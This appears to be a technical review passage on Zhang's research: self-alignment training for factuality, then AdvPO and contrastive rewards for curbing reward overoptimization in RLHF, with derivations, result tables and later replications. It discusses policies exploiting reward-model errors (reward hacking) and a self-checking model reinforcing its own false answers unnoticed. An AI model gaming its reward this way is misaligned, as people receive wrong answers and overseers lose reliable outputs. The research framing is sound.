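Training for factuality can differ from training for honesty, which would teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Zhang and colleagues contrast their work with honesty training and focus instead on cases where the model has the knowledge. They nevertheless say that their method balances giving accurate information with acknowledging limitations.

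The short-answer results suggest the opposite. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, so the rise in informative answers from 88% to 98% means the model declined to answer less often. That is good if the additional answers were correct, but nearly 45% of its answers were still untruthful.

The team also examined 100 of the remaining wrong answers. In many, the model answered a question it should have challenged or declined. When asked for the biggest university in "the country", it named Berkeley without asking which country. It also named the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine when asked what link a fraudulent paper on autism had confirmed. The team suggests using human-annotated data to teach the model to say "I am not sure" or point out a false premise, which would require the labelling that self-alignment was meant to avoid.

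### Later work on factuality training

Zhang's method collects all its answers before training, so they become less typical of the model's output as the model changes. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proposed RLFH, a method in which the current model writes and judges new answers throughout training. The model splits each answer into statements, checks them against retrieved Wikipedia passages, and rates how informative they are. PPO then rewards or penalizes individual statements instead of the whole answer.

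RLFH raised Llama-3.1-8B's biography FActScore from 48.7% to 55.8%. Incorrect facts per biography fell from 12.5 to 11.0, while the number of correct facts barely changed. The model also answered fewer biography prompts, down from 84% to 79%, and Qwen2.5-7B's response rate fell from 73% to 59%. RLFH avoids the rise in errors seen in the namesake's LLaMA2 results, but it gives the judge reference documents, and some of its accuracy comes from answering fewer prompts.

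Wen and colleagues warn that a model which checks itself could make mistakes and then approve them, leaving people little chance of noticing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) raises a similar concern about a family of methods that includes self-rewarding, in which a model scores its own answers and trains on the results. Zhang's method is exposed to this risk when the model gives a false answer a high p(True), because DPO then reinforces that answer.

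Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, found that reasoning models often reach the right fact while thinking and then leave it out of the final answer. Their method labels each reasoning step by type, such as retrieval or self-verification, and learns which sequences of steps tend to help or hurt. Training then gives more weight to the steps that distinguish good reasoning from bad.

On a set of general-knowledge questions, MR-ALIGN raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 34.10% to 37.34% and cut the rate at which the model lost a correct fact from 9.89% to 7.20%. Most of the gain came from questions where the reasoning and the answer had disagreed, and little changed where both had been wrong. Training of this kind helps a model use what it knows but doesn't supply missing facts. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it raised accuracy from 4.51% to 5.11%, while giving the untrained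 model web search raised it to 66.44%.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can even be harmful because it teaches a model to produce plausible claims beyond its knowledge. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports fewer hallucinations when the training answers contain only facts the base model already has. *FAITH* (2026) adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to the prompt to try to make its answers both factual and honest.

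An independent study by Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, casts doubt on much of this progress. They rebuilt five factuality methods, including FAITH, and could not fully reproduce any of them. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method, they found almost no significant gains over the base model. On SimpleQA, the base model declined to answer 81% of questions, while the model trained with their version of FAITH answered all of them and got 95% wrong. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers and left out one of FAITH's stages, so the methods may do better at full scale.

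Amatya and colleagues also found that common factuality scores, including FActScore, count true claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing those claims lowered the measured accuracy of long answers by 4 to 15 points. They did not test the namesake's method, but its biography results were measured with FActScore and could have the same weakness. GPT-4 did judge the method's biographies more relevant than those from one competing training method and from the version without SK-Tuning, but did not compare them with the base model's.

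## AdvPO and contrastive rewards: limiting reward overoptimization

In 2024 Zhang also worked on two ways to limit reward overoptimization. AdvPO, on which Zhang and Jean-François Ton were joint first authors, trains the model more cautiously where the reward model has little data. A companion paper describes contrastive rewards, which score each response relative to what the model could already do.

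Zhang, Ton and colleagues retitled the AdvPO paper *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* for NeurIPS 2024 and added several comparisons, but did not change the method.

### The cost of reward-model ensembles

The usual way to find unreliable rewards was to train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting points. If their scores for a response differ, at least some of them are wrong. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied two ways to use these differences. One takes the lowest score in the group. The other takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance, so a response with scores of 1, 5 and 9 ranks below one with scores of 4, 5 and 6.

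An ensemble takes a lot of memory because every reward model has to stay available during training. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on a language model with only 2 billion parameters needed about 90 GB of storage. A developer with a fixed budget has to use smaller reward models, which tend to be less accurate.

LoRA ensembles save memory by sharing one network and giving each member a small set of extra weights, but every member still has to score every response. According to *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), earlier research found that LoRA ensembles worked about as well as full ones for picking the best of several answers. Ensembles that varied only the last layer helped much less. This gives some reason for caution about AdvPO, which also estimates uncertainty only from the last layer, though with a different calculation.

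### A confidence width for rewards

AdvPO needs only one reward model and reuses the confidence width from Zhang's bandit research. The predicted reward is φ̂ᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the embedding and φ̂ is the vector of last-layer weights. Zhang and colleagues expect the weights to be less reliable than the embedding, because the weights depend entirely on the preference data, while the embedding draws on what the language model learned from its huge training text.

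The matrix M = cI + Σ eeᵀ adds up the embeddings of both responses in every comparison. The theorem behind the method states that, with probability 1 − δ,

|r(x, y) − φ̂ᵀe(x, y)| ≤ b√(e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹e(x, y)) + constant

where r is the true reward. The number b grows as δ shrinks, since a more certain bound has to be wider. M⁻¹ can be computed once, before policy training starts, so each width then takes little work.

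The proof assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that its neural tangent kernel is positive definite. This kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the output for another. If it is positive definite, no input's effect is a combination of the others' effects. Together, these assumptions allow Zhang and colleagues to treat the network as nearly linear. Real networks have finite width, and they defend the assumptions mainly by citing earlier language model research that made similar ones.

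The experiments also depart from the theorem. Zhang and colleagues could not work out the right b in advance, so they tried four values of b² (1, 5, 10 and 15) and kept the one that worked best on validation data. The probability that the resulting region contains the true weights is therefore unknown.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

AdvPO considers every weight vector φ within a distance b of φ̂, where the distance is √((φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂)). It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of these vectors:

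max over policies, min over φ: E[φᵀe(x, y)] − E[φᵀe(x, y_ref)] − β·KL

Here y comes from the policy and y_ref is a reference response to the same prompt, such as one that people preferred. The inner minimum has an exact solution:

1. Let g be the mean embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The first two terms are then φᵀg.
2. Write φ as φ̂ + v, where v is the error in the weights. The reward part becomes φ̂ᵀg + vᵀg.
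3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, vᵀg cannot fall below −b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), and one choice of v reaches that value.
4. The policy therefore maximizes φ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β·KL.

The penalty is small when the policy's average response resembles the average reference, or differs from it only in ways that the preference data cover well. PPO requires a score for each response, so AdvPO uses the reward under the worst-case weights. This reduces a response's reward more the further the response lies along the uncertain direction in which the policy has moved.

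A small example without references shows how this differs from penalizing each response separately. Let M be diag(100, 1), so the data cover the first feature well and the second poorly, and let b be 1. The policy gives two responses equally often, with embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each has a width of 1, so penalizing them separately gives an average penalty of 1. Their mean embedding is (0, 0), so AdvPO's penalty is 0. Any error in the second weight that overestimates one response's reward underestimates the other's by the same amount, so the average reward is unaffected.

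The smaller penalty can still give better protection. Suppose the reward model puts a weight of 0.5 on the second feature, but the true weight is −0.5. A separate penalty of 1 lowers both scores equally, to −0.5 and −1.5, so training still favours the first response, which is actually worse. Under AdvPO, a policy that always gave the first response would have a predicted reward of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, for a total of −0.5. An even mix scores zero, so training would not favour shifting from it to the first response.

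However, each user receives one response, not the average, and the even mix still gives the bad response half the time. AdvPO also averages over prompts, so an overrated answer to one question can cancel out an underrated answer to another.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is in general less pessimistic than a separate penalty. The proof relies on the fact that the length of an average of vectors is never more than the average of their lengths. It compares the two penalties using the same width and the same b, so it doesn't cover penalties based on ensemble variance. Whether less pessimism produces a better policy has to be tested by experiment.

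### What the experiments found

The first experiments used a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. It relabelled two datasets, Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). Zhang and colleagues added random errors to 30% of the labels, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model on them, and used that model to train a LLaMA policy of the same size. They removed the KL penalty to make overoptimization as severe as possible.

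PPO led to overoptimization on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the starting model. The conference version also reports how closely each measure of uncertainty tracked the gap between proxy and gold rewards during PPO training, with 1 as a perfect correlation:

| Measure of uncertainty | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Width from one 7B reward model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
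| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

The width did at least as well as an ensemble three times its size. Using five 3B models instead of three did not fix the failure on TL;DR, which suggests the size of the reward models mattered more than their number. But the reward gap and the width both tend to grow as PPO training continues, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that the width can be used to identify which of several answers to the same prompt is overrated.

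The second set of experiments used a reward model trained on real human preferences and compared the finished policies on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. If its two verdicts differed or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows the percentage of comparisons AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| AdvPO's opponent | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
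|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| Separate penalty for each response, using the width | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 43 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| The same ensemble with references | 38 / 21.5 | 76 / 19 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
| Five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 19 | 84 / 16 |

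AdvPO won every comparison, but the references seem to account for much of its success on TL;DR. There it led both PPO and AdvPO without references by 57 points, but it led PPO with references by only 16. A gap that large, from 55 wins and 39 losses, would arise by chance about one time in eight if the two methods were equally good.

References mattered less on HH, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their uneven quality. They did not help the 3B ensemble on TL;DR, so references alone are not enough. Without references, using the width as a separate penalty for each response still beat PPO, by 50% to 30% on TL;DR and by 33.5% to 27% on HH. The results do not include a direct comparison between PPO and AdvPO without references, which would have isolated the effect of the worst-case objective.

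### Contrastive rewards

The companion paper, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), bases its whole method on comparison with existing answers. The researchers sample up to five baseline responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and the reward model scores them. PPO then trains on the new response's score minus the baseline average. Wei Shen and Zhang contributed equally.

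Suppose the baseline answers average 2 on a hard prompt and 6 on an easy one. A new answer that scores 4 on the hard prompt earns a reward of 2, while one that scores 6.5 on the easy prompt earns only 0.5. Subtracting the same number from the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best, so any benefit must come from how PPO learns, for instance because scores from easy and hard prompts become more comparable. The same reasoning applies to PPO with references in the AdvPO experiments.

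Shen and colleagues also offer a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. It gives the average contrastive reward as a product of three factors. One factor shrinks as the reward model's error rates rise, so prompts it scores unreliably would have less influence on training. The formula needs more assumptions than the theorem states. For example, the average contrastive reward is 0.5 when the reward model is perfect, the baseline always fails and the new policy succeeds half the time, but the formula gives 0.

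The experimental evidence is stronger. With 7B LLaMA models and the same mix of GPT-4 and human judging, contrastive rewards beat PPO by 17.7 points on harmlessness, 28 on summarization and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. The lead on helpfulness is 23 points in one table and 18.5 in another. The 23-point figure is probably a copying error, since its win, tie and loss figures are identical to those for a different comparison on summarization.

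More baseline samples generally helped. On summarization, contrastive rewards led PPO by 3 points with one sample, 15 with three and 28 with five. On a test that uses manipulative prompts to extract dangerous answers, a Mistral-7B model trained with contrastive rewards gave such answers 4.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% after PPO. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, was almost the same as PPO's (6.90 against 6.88).

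### Later tests and rival methods

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct outside test of AdvPO in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found no public code for AdvPO, so they implemented it themselves. They compared it with their own method, SignCert-PO, and with Dr.GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred each policy's answer to the dataset's reference answer, in percent.

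| Task and model | Before RL | Dr.GRPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

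AdvPO beat Dr.GRPO in five of the six settings, though by only 0.1 points in one, and did clearly worse in the sixth. On AlpacaFarm, a test of instruction-following, it mostly prevented the damage Dr.GRPO caused but didn't improve much on the starting model. These results support using AdvPO as a safeguard, but it looks less dependable than the 2024 results suggest. Ono and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their description of the AdvPO baseline covers the uncertainty penalty but not the reference responses.

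Their timings also qualify the claim that AdvPO is lightweight. It saves memory, but in this implementation each training step took 45% longer than with Dr.GRPO on the Pythia 1B model and 53% longer on the Qwen 1.5B model. An ensemble of three smaller reward models added almost no time.

SignCert-PO also uses the reward model's last layer, but it calculates how far the last-layer weights would have to move before an above-average answer became below-average, or the reverse. Answers that would flip easily count for less in training, and those that would flip most easily count in the opposite direction. SignCert-PO needs only the current answers and the reward model's weights, while AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's model.

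The penalty in AdvPO's closed form varies with each answer's embedding, so Ono and colleagues go too far when they argue that a single worst-case reward penalizes reliable and unreliable answers alike. But the penalty varies along one shared direction, so AdvPO can't adjust for different errors in different answers, whereas SignCert-PO can.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) better support AdvPO's basic premise. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited the reward model had unusual internal representations. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance, which, like AdvPO's width, gives more weight to differences in directions where the comparison data vary little. However, they first trained the reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences, and measured distance from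 the fine-tuned model's responses. The last layer of an ordinary reward model may not separate the responses that exploit it as clearly.

Other researchers have changed how the reward model represents uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response and penalizes each uncertain response separately. AdvPO was meant to improve on this approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) adds calibrated intervals to the reward model and uses them to weight each response in training. It reports less exploitation of the reward model than with standard GRPO, the algorithm from which Dr.GRPO derives.

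The choice of uncertainty method may matter less than the reward model it is built on. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ensemble and Bayesian methods on accuracy and calibration and found that model size and initialization had the most effect. It concluded that most earlier projects could have done better with different design choices, especially by starting from a model already tuned for judging responses. It did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better policies.

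Another option is to make the reward model itself harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models on adversarial inputs. The resulting policies drifted less from the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, and an AI judge preferred them. Both results held even for a strongly adversarially trained reward model that had a higher loss on held-out data than the ordinary one, so performance on a fixed test set is an incomplete guide to how well a reward model withstands optimization.

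### Errors that the embedding does not reveal

AdvPO's width measures how well the preference data cover a response, not whether the labels are right. If the people who compared answers consistently favoured confident ones, including false ones, the reward model would learn to score such answers highly. Confident false answers would then be common in the data and have a small width, so AdvPO would barely penalize them. Ensembles can miss the same kind of error because their members can all learn the same mistake.

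Two responses, such as summaries that differ only in a date, can also have nearly the same embedding even when one is much worse. No choice of last-layer weights could then give them very different rewards. The theorem includes an added constant that allows for such errors, but AdvPO's penalty omits it.

Another gap in AdvPO is that M counts each response separately, while people's choices reveal only differences between responses. If both answers in every pair were equally formal, the comparisons would contain no information about whether people like formality. Formality would still appear well covered in M, so the width would be too small if the policy later became more formal. Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian alternative that would avoid this problem by building its matrix from the differences between paired responses, but it also needs the reward model's training data.

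It is also uncertain whether AdvPO helps with much larger models. Zhang and colleagues used policies with 7 billion parameters and left tests near 70 billion to future work, and Ono and colleagues tested AdvPO only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. Larger reward models may make fewer mistakes, leaving less for AdvPO to correct. But more capable policies may also be better at finding the mistakes that remain.
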